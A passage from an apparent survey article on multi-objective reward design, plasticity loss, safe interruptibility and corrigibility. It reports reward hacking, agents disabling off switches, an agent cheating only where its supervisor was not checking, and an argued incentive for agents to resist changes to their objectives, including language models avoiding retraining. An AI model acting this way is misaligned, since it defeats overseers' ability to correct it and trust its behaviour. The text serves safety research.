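where τ controls how strongly the weights react. With τ = 1 and equal original weights, an objective that has received 3 points falls to a weight of 12%, and one that has received 1 point rises to 88%. The system then multiplies the token probabilities together using these weights, includes a version of the prompt that lists all the objectives, and strengthens the result in a series of small updates.

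The adjustment stops a reply from neglecting any one objective but also weakens the user's control. At τ = 1, a lead of about 1.4 points cancels a four-to-one preference. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the user's choice.

### How many models are enough?

A company may prefer to offer a few finished models that it has tested thoroughly. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm called PALM for choosing them. PALM relaxes the convex coverage set by requiring only that, for every choice of weights, some model in the portfolio comes close to the best possible value.

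PALM lays out a grid of weights that is finer where a weight is small. On an evenly spaced grid with steps of 0.1, the closest match to (0.95, 0.05) could be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. PALM then trains a model for one point and works out which other points that model already covers by calculating upper limits on what any model could achieve, much as optimistic linear support does. It trains another model only if some points are still not covered, and finally removes models that the rest make redundant.

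For d objectives, the portfolio contains at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d − 1)

models, where μ and α set how much loss the developers accept. This limit is very loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the guarantee allows a loss of 20% of the best value plus a fixed amount, and the limit is still about 557 models for two objectives and more than 230,000 for three. The experiments are more encouraging. PALM's portfolios generally had smaller gaps than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

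A portfolio also helps people who cannot express their preferences as numbers. Kim and colleagues point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may dislike the model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. It is easier to compare a few models and pick one.

### Training a model to be steered later

A user can also steer a finished model by having it write several replies and keeping the one that scores best on the objective they care about. This works poorly if the model has learned a single compromise between objectives. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* in which each reply is a number y between 0 and 1. One reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A model trained on the equally weighted sum always answers 0.5,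 which earns 0.75 on both rewards, so generating more replies doesn't give the user a better one to choose.

Takakura and colleagues instead train the model on the reward of the reply the user picks. If the user picks the better of two replies, the best model spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. A user who cares about only one of the two rewards then gets 0.83 on average, whichever reward it is. With more replies to choose from, the best model concentrates its answers near 0 and 1.

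### Quality against control

Luo and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. They varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and scored the replies with two reward models.

The methods that involved training (separate training, Rewards-in-Context and MOD) gave better control, with replies shifting smoothly from helpful to funny as the weights changed. But they generally scored lower than the training-free methods, which left the model unchanged. Listing the objectives and weights in the prompt gave high scores, but the results bunched together, so changing a weight had a less predictable effect. MATO also scored high, and its results were better spread than those of the other training-free methods.

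The trained models' low scores are surprising, because the models were graded by the same two reward models they were trained on. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They also found that trained models sometimes exploited flaws in the reward models and produced replies with little content. The comparison covered only one pair of objectives and one model, so it is unclear how general this pattern is.

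In a larger test of the training-free methods, each of 945 questions came with four preferences drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o graded the replies, and a reply succeeded if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on every preference. Qwen3-8B succeeded 43% of the time without the preferences in its prompt, 70% with them, and 75% with MATO, so most of the improvement came from including the preferences in the prompt. All the methods generally did worse as the number of preferences grew from two to ten.

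The methods also spend their computing time at different stages.

| Method | Training (hours) | Writing (seconds per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each set of weights | 144 | 0.05 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| MOD | 131 | 0.12 |
| MATO | 0 | 0.16 |

MATO suits objectives that change often, because adding one only requires writing a sentence. For a popular chatbot whose objectives rarely change, tripling the time per token could soon use more compute than a few hours of training.

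### Changing the weights during training

Developers can also vary the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve maths problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Some objectives are easier to learn than others, so with fixed weights, training continues to emphasise objectives on which the model has stopped improving.

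One of Lu and colleagues' methods keeps the developers' weights but multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is higher when the latest version of the model extends the range of trade-offs found so far. They tested this with three training algorithms and three sets of weights. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy, length and clarity all improved in four of the nine combinations. In the other five, at least one of these measures got worse.

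The other method changes the objectives' weights, giving more weight to those that contribute most to the model's overall progress. With Qwen3-8B, it found better trade-offs than fixed weights did. It is intended for developers who have no set preferences, and would be a poor fit for those who want a particular balance, because the weights depend on the model's progress.

### When one objective pushes another down

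Training on a weighted sum can raise the total while making one objective worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain when this happens. For a small training step of size η, the change in objective k is approximately

η × covariance(Rₖ, R)

where R is the total reward and the covariance is over the replies that the model currently writes. An objective improves if replies with a high total also tend to score well on it, and gets worse if they tend to score badly.

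In the example with two replies, the first objective gives them rewards of 1 and 0, and their equally weighted totals are 0.5 and 1. The covariance is −0.125, so with η = 1 the formula predicts that the first objective's average reward will fall from 0.5 to 0.375; the exact value is 0.38. After ten such steps, with drift measured each time from the latest model instead of the original one, the first reply's probability is below 1%.

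The weights were equal, but the second objective had more influence because its rewards were larger. *Separate normalisation* corrects for this difference in scale. Many current models learn with GRPO, which samples several replies to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average and spread. A variant, GDPO, scores the replies this way on each objective separately and then adds the scores. If the group contained one sample of each reply, GRPO would give the first reply −1 and the second +1. GDPO would give each reply +1 on one objective and −1 on the other, for a total of zero, so training would favour neither.

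Equal scales do not guarantee better training, though. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried both algorithms on a model that turns players' searches into instructions for a search engine, and found both less stable than learning from a fixed set of scored replies (*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*).

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives on maths problems, again rewarding accuracy, brevity and clarity. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to learn under one of them. The other eight, including dynamic weighting, made its answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B and the same training procedure, accuracy fell only under the plain weighted sum. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell in all but Qwen3-8B. Results from one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, and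 Lu and colleagues had run their main tests on Qwen3-8B.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target and otherwise leaves the weights alone. On the maths problems, it reached a final accuracy of 44%, compared with 36% for a plain weighted sum. On easier problems, where all three objectives were already improving together, it finished at most 0.02 below the weighted sum on any of them. COVER reduced the decline in accuracy but didn't eliminate it, and Lu and Jiang think that part of the problem lies in the model. For example, training can stall when a model initially gives the best reply a very low probability.

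### Ablation and withdrawal

Researchers often report results "without" a reward component, but most come from *ablations*, in which they train a new model that never receives that component. In *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model learns to answer questions by calling software tools, sometimes several in a row. The reward has four components: a valid output format, calls that match the tools' specifications, calls that run without errors, and a correct answer.

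| Parts of the reward | All questions | Questions needing two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66% | 1% |
| Format, answer and error-free calls | 64% | 13% |
| Format, answer and matching calls | 71% | 15% |
| All four | 99% | 98% |

Neither of the middle components helps much alone, but together they raise overall accuracy by 32 points. The effect of leaving out a component therefore depends on which others remain.

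*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ablation of a five-part reward for tool use. Leaving out either the penalty for unnecessary calls or the bonus for choosing the right tools lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points.

These experiments show which reward components a model needs in order to learn. Removing a component partway through training could have a quite different effect, because the model has already learned with it. For example, a model trained on all four parts of Kulkarni and colleagues' reward might keep making valid calls without a reward for them, because it can't get correct answers otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to copy a partly trained model, continue training one copy on the full reward and the other without the component, and compare the two.

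Choi and colleagues' reward comes closer to adding and removing components during training, because two of its seven parts do not apply to every search. One scores the extra queries that the model can suggest to widen a search. If the model suggests none, the reward is the average of the remaining parts. Training on this reward improved the ranking of search results by 3.5 points over training on the final results alone. But this averaging creates a loophole. If a model scores 0.9 on six parts and 0.5 on its extra queries, its average is 0.84. It could raise that average to 0.9 by suggesting no extra queries, unless the search results got noticeably worse.

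### Gaming a sum of rewards

When a reward is the sum of several terms, a model can be rewarded for doing everything well except the task itself. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a language model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. Each answer earned between 0 and 1 points, depending on how many words it shared with the correct answer. The model earned extra points for basing its answer on the text it had found, and lost points for searching too many times, repeating searches and making invalid calls.

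After 500 training steps, the model answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. After 1,000 steps, its training reward had gone up, but only 19.9% of its answers were right. About 88% of its answers appeared to be based on the search results, so a developer who watched only the reward and the search behaviour would have thought the model was improving. Training collapsed around step 1,302, when the replies became extremely long. Verma doubled the maximum length, and training collapsed again.

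Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem, because the model could always earn the other points without being right. The solution was to multiply those points by a *gate* that depends on the score c for correctness:

reward = c + c × σ(c) × (points for search behaviour)

Here σ is the logistic function, which makes the gate 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. Suppose good search behaviour is worth 0.5 points. Adding the gate then lowers the score for a wrong answer with good search behaviour from 0.5 under a plain sum to 0, and the score for a right one from 1.5 to 1.37.

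The model stopped exploiting the reward after this change. In a separate ablation, a model trained without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the gate may not be the only thing that prevents a collapse. The gate also cancels penalties, so the model gets no extra penalty for making dozens of pointless searches before a completely wrong answer. If almost every answer is wrong, as may happen early in training on a hard task, the model learns almost nothing about searching well. Designers can still reweight the gated points like any other components, since each is a new quantity to measure.

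Kulkarni and colleagues solved a similar problem by changing a weight. When correct answers earned too few points, their model learned to make valid calls that led to wrong answers, and it stopped improving. After they made correctness worth 5 of the 10 available points, the model learned the task. The same change might not have worked for Verma's agent, but this result suggests that a gate is not always necessary.

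Removing a component can also expose a problem that it was limiting. Abdelaziz and colleagues reward their model for completing every necessary step, which encourages it to make extra calls in case one helps. They penalise the model only when it exceeds a budget, for example six calls on a task that needs four. Without the penalty, that incentive would remain. Verma similarly found that a model rewarded only for correct answers searched far more often than necessary without becoming more accurate.

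## Does withdrawing an objective undo its effects?

When the warehouse designers set the weight on energy to zero, the energy term immediately stops counting in the robot's choices. But the robot has spent months driving carefully to save energy, and much of what it did and learned in that time remains.

| Left by the energy objective | Gone once the weight is zero? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
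| The energy term in each choice | Yes | Nothing more |
| The habits of a separate policy network | No | Further training |
| Network features that track energy use | No | Retraining or a reset |
| Records with few fast trips in them | No | New exploration |
| Scratches on the floor | No | Repairs |

A robot that compares stored values can change its behaviour immediately. A robot with a separate policy network, like the actor in SAC-D, keeps driving carefully until it has trained on the new total. The leftover features may do no harm, and they would be useful if energy started to count again. The lack of fast trips is a bigger problem, because the robot's estimates for fast driving may be poor when it needs them.

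The scratches are a side effect of saving energy. Careful mode does 4 units of damage per run, so a thousand runs leave 4,000 units behind. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested a similar case in which an agent earns points only for reaching a goal, and a box stands in its way. On the shorter path, the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't move it back from, while a longer path keeps the box movable. Both learning algorithms they tested took the shorter path. Withdrawing the reward for the goal afterwards would not free the box.

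Leike and colleagues discuss penalising such effects, but the penalty needs a baseline. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may reach its goal and then undo the useful result as well. They suggest discouraging irreversible actions instead, which would suit designers who expect to change the task later.

### When early experience dominates

A neural network can fit its first data so closely that it learns poorly from later data, a problem called *primacy bias*. In a test called heavy priming, an agent makes 2,000 moves and then updates its network 100,000 times on its stored experience. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this can make the agent overfit to its early experience. Data augmentation, which varies the images the agent learns from, reduced the damage and helped the agent recover.

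Networks can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep improving with training. This differs from forgetting, since a network may remember an old task well and still be unable to learn a new one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). With PPO, the robot learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

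PPO also collapsed when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become *dormant*, meaning they were almost never active. Long training can therefore damage a learner even if nobody changes its task, and the damage may not show until the designers need it to learn something new.

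*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar decline in Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, as it cycled through several Atari games. Rainbow played each game for 20 million frames at a time and kept its network and stored experience when the game changed. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. Dormant units and growing network parameters often accompany it, but neither reliably indicates whether a network can still learn.

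### What happens when the reward itself changes?

Experiments that change the reward show milder effects than those that change the friction or the game. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reversed the sign of the reward partway through training in a small test environment. The actor-critic algorithm A2C and two versions of Disco103, a learning rule discovered by automated search, all recovered almost completely.

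*Reward Inflation* (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to run forward for a million steps and then rewarded it for running backward. The paper's technique, also called reward inflation, had reduced the number of dormant units, and it sped up recovery over the 200,000 steps after the switch. Later in training, agents performed about equally well with or without it. Each group had only eight runs, and the difference in recovery was barely significant (p = 0.044). The experiment also did not establish that having fewer dormant units caused the faster recovery.

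In *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that provide phone coverage after a disaster. The reward for serving a user rose from 5 to 10 to 20 points as demand increased, then the cycle repeated. After each change, their method briefly added noise to parts of the policy network and reset the optimiser's record of past gradients, while a penalty kept the new policy close to the old one. Returns were 26.3% higher than with the best alternative, and there were about 75% fewer collisions. But the users' movements changed at the same time as the reward, and none of the alternatives protected against plasticity loss. The drones also learned from a single total reward, so the experiment did not test separate reward components.

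### Resets and old records

Dohare and colleagues kept their walking robot learning with *continual backpropagation*, which repeatedly gives a few little-used units new random parameters. A penalty on large parameters also helped, although in the test with constant friction it made the parameters so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50 remedies and found that general methods that keep a network from fitting its data too closely, such as this penalty, often do better than specialised ones.

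A more drastic remedy is to reset part of the network, usually its last few layers, and let it relearn from stored experience. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls this a simple solution for agents that store experience, but notes that it is unclear which old parameters and data to keep. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* found that the results also depend heavily on the time between resets. To avoid a sudden loss of ability, an agent can keep several networks, reset one at a time, and use the oldest network's value estimates to help choose among the actions they propose.

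Remedies for plasticity loss do not always combine well. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that resets worked better alone than with layer normalisation, a common way of stabilising networks. They also found that plasticity loss was worst early in training, so a remedy applied only when the task changes may come too late.

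A reset is a partial restart in which the agent keeps mainly its records, and these can mislead it too. Luo compared Disco103 with a deep Q-network in a game of catching a falling object, with the controls reversed partway through. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better, leading by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change. But when both learners had equally large stores of experience, the Q-network led by 0.090. When the Q-network's store was also cleared at the change, its lead grew to 0.315, because outdated records had been holding it back.

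Clearing all of an agent's old records can be just as harmful as keeping them. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) changed a task in one region and trained agents only there. Agents that kept their old records overestimated the rewards in that region, while agents that started with no records forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old records only where the environment has changed.

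Recording each reward component separately avoids part of this problem. Recorded totals become wrong once energy stops counting, but the robot can recalculate them from the components. But separate records don't supply the missing fast trips or protect the network from plasticity loss.

### Have researchers tested decomposed learners?

The closest test is in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026). An agent moved through four rooms, earning 1 point for reaching a green box and losing 1 for reaching a yellow one. The next task reversed the rewards, and the agent went through both tasks twice. The floor was also slippery, so a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice, with a probability that drifted over time.

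One method keeps several copies of the successor features' parameters in a chain. The first copy learns from new experience, and each copy pulls its neighbours towards itself. Later copies change more slowly, so they pull the first one back if a few unusual trips change it too much. The method worked better with successor features than with ordinary action values, and both versions did better than resetting the last layer of a deep Q-network halfway through training.

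The conditions in this experiment differed from those in the research favouring resets, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The floor changed gradually and old conditions returned, so the agent had more to gain from remembering. Chua and colleagues did not measure plasticity directly, and a single reset is a limited test of resetting. The experiment also does not show what happens when designers withdraw a component, because the agent learned its own features from images and had no separate component to remove.

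*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) introduced an earlier method that also improved learning in changing grids and mazes. To measure the lasting effects of withdrawing an objective, researchers could train two copies of a decomposed agent, one with energy in its reward and one without. They could then remove energy from the first copy's reward and compare how quickly the two learn the same new task.

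### Orseau and Armstrong on interruptions

Designers also need an agent that lets them withdraw an objective. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied the related problem of stopping an agent while it works. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Fetching boxes therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers would rather it went out.

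Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually chooses its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's actions rather than as an event in its environment.

Q-learning then already has the right property, because its updates assume that the best available action comes next, even if a person imposed a different one. SARSA's values include the effects of interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, with a discount of 0.5, the best plan earns 1 point per move and is worth 2 in total, while an alternative earns 0.9 per move and is worth 1.8. If interruptions spoil the best plan at least half the time, its value drops below 1.75, and SARSA learns to prefer the alternative. A small change fixes this by making SARSA update its values after an interruption with an action drawn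 from its own policy instead of the imposed one.

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so people cannot interrupt it every time while it is learning. It is also unclear whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, particularly those that search for a good policy without learning action values.

### The off switch in a gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested these predictions in a small grid. The agent has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the run ends. It can disable the interruptions beforehand by taking a longer route and pressing a button. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, did not.

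This worked only after Rainbow's code was changed so that it learned from the action the system imposed during an interruption, rather than the one the agent chose. For example, the agent might choose to move left while the system made it move up into a wall. If Rainbow had recorded a failed move left, the interruption would have looked like part of the environment, and the agent would have had a reason to avoid it.

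*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that Leike and colleagues were not quite right to attribute the results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt tested two on-policy versions of SARSA, one that updates with the action its policy would have chosen ("virtual") and one that uses the action actually taken ("empirical"). They also tested *evolution strategies*, which vary whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. In a second task, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

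| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

An agent that ignores interference with its actions accepts being switched off, but for the same reason it does not avoid damaging its own ability to act.

Langlois and Everitt also gave the agents a reward with a flaw they could exploit. Before letting an agent act in the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and stopped the agent if it cheated there. Q-learning cheated in both places and was caught. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable here, even though it earned less reward, because it made the flaw obvious.

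### Would an agent protect its objectives?

Interrupting an agent does not change its objectives. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, so their result does not cover cases where designers want to change it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) repeats Omohundro's (2008) argument that a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to prevent such changes, because it would probably not achieve its current objective if people gave it a new one. For the same reason, it may hide faults in its objective that its designers would want to repair.

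Suppose the warehouse robot has weights (1, 1, 0) and can predict that its designers will withdraw the energy objective before it reaches junction 2. After the change, it would drive fast, which scores 4 by its current weights, whereas careful driving scores 5. If a detour out of radio range prevented the change but used an extra half unit of energy, the robot would score 4.5 instead of 4 by taking it.

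The robot's incentive depends on how it counts future rewards. If it counts each reward using the weights that apply when the reward arrives, fast driving will be worth 9 after the energy objective is withdrawn. The robot gains 4 points from the withdrawal, so it has a reason to bring it about. Most of the agents in earlier experiments would not try to influence such a change, because they plan as if their weights will never change and do not model their designers.

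*Utility indifference* is a proposal to remove both incentives with a compensating reward. Armstrong suggested such rewards for interruptions, and Soares and colleagues (2015) used them to make an agent indifferent to a change in its utility function. In the first case above, the robot would receive 1 point when the designers withdraw the energy objective. It would expect 5 points with or without the change, and the detour would only waste energy.

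Taylor and colleagues want more than indifference. They list three requirements for an agent with switchable objectives:

- it has no incentive to cause or prevent a switch,
- it has an incentive to preserve its ability to be switched, and
- it has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism.

They knew of no proposal that met all three. The compensated robot fails the second, since it would not spend even a little energy on repairing a broken radio receiver. It would also prepare badly for a change it knew was coming. If it could use half a unit of energy to fit tyres that save one unit in careful mode, it would fit them even if the designers were certain to withdraw the energy objective before it used them, because the compensation makes up for everything it loses in the switch. Orseau and Armstrong leave a similar problem open for scheduled interruptions, where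 the agent should get its work ready without resisting the interruption.

Other proposals have faults too. If designers reward an agent for shutting down when they want it to, the agent has a reason to make them want to shut it down. An agent that is unsure of its true objective may welcome correction, because its designers know more about the objective than it does. But Taylor and colleagues point out that it would stop welcoming correction if it became confident in the wrong objective. Some language models have already behaved strategically in tests to avoid being changed by further training.

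### Are agents with several objectives easier to correct?

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in an essay that AI safety researchers should pay more attention to agents with several objectives, because each objective can limit the harm done in pursuit of the others. For example, an agent told only to make people happy might confine them somewhere pleasant, but an objective to protect their autonomy would count against this. By the same reasoning, withdrawing an objective can remove a safeguard against harm from pursuing the others.

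One reader of the essay asked whether this was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward. The reader still saw advantages over any single reward, because people can inspect the separate values and change how the agent combines them while it is running.

Smith and colleagues also list reasons for doubt. An agent with more objectives may be harder to predict, because the objectives can combine in many more ways. If its objectives conflict strongly, the agent might also gain by modifying or removing some of them itself, a problem that Smith and colleagues consider unresolved.

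Making the weights easy to change does not remove an agent's reason to protect them. The warehouse robot loses the same point whether it stores one total or three components, but separate components make its reasoning easier to see. With one total, the designers would learn only that the robot rates the detour at 4.5 and the direct route at 4. If it stored components, they would see that it expects to deliver 9 parcels and use 5 units of energy on the direct route. Those are the figures for fast driving, which the robot would never choose under its current weights, so the designers could infer that it expects the weights to change.
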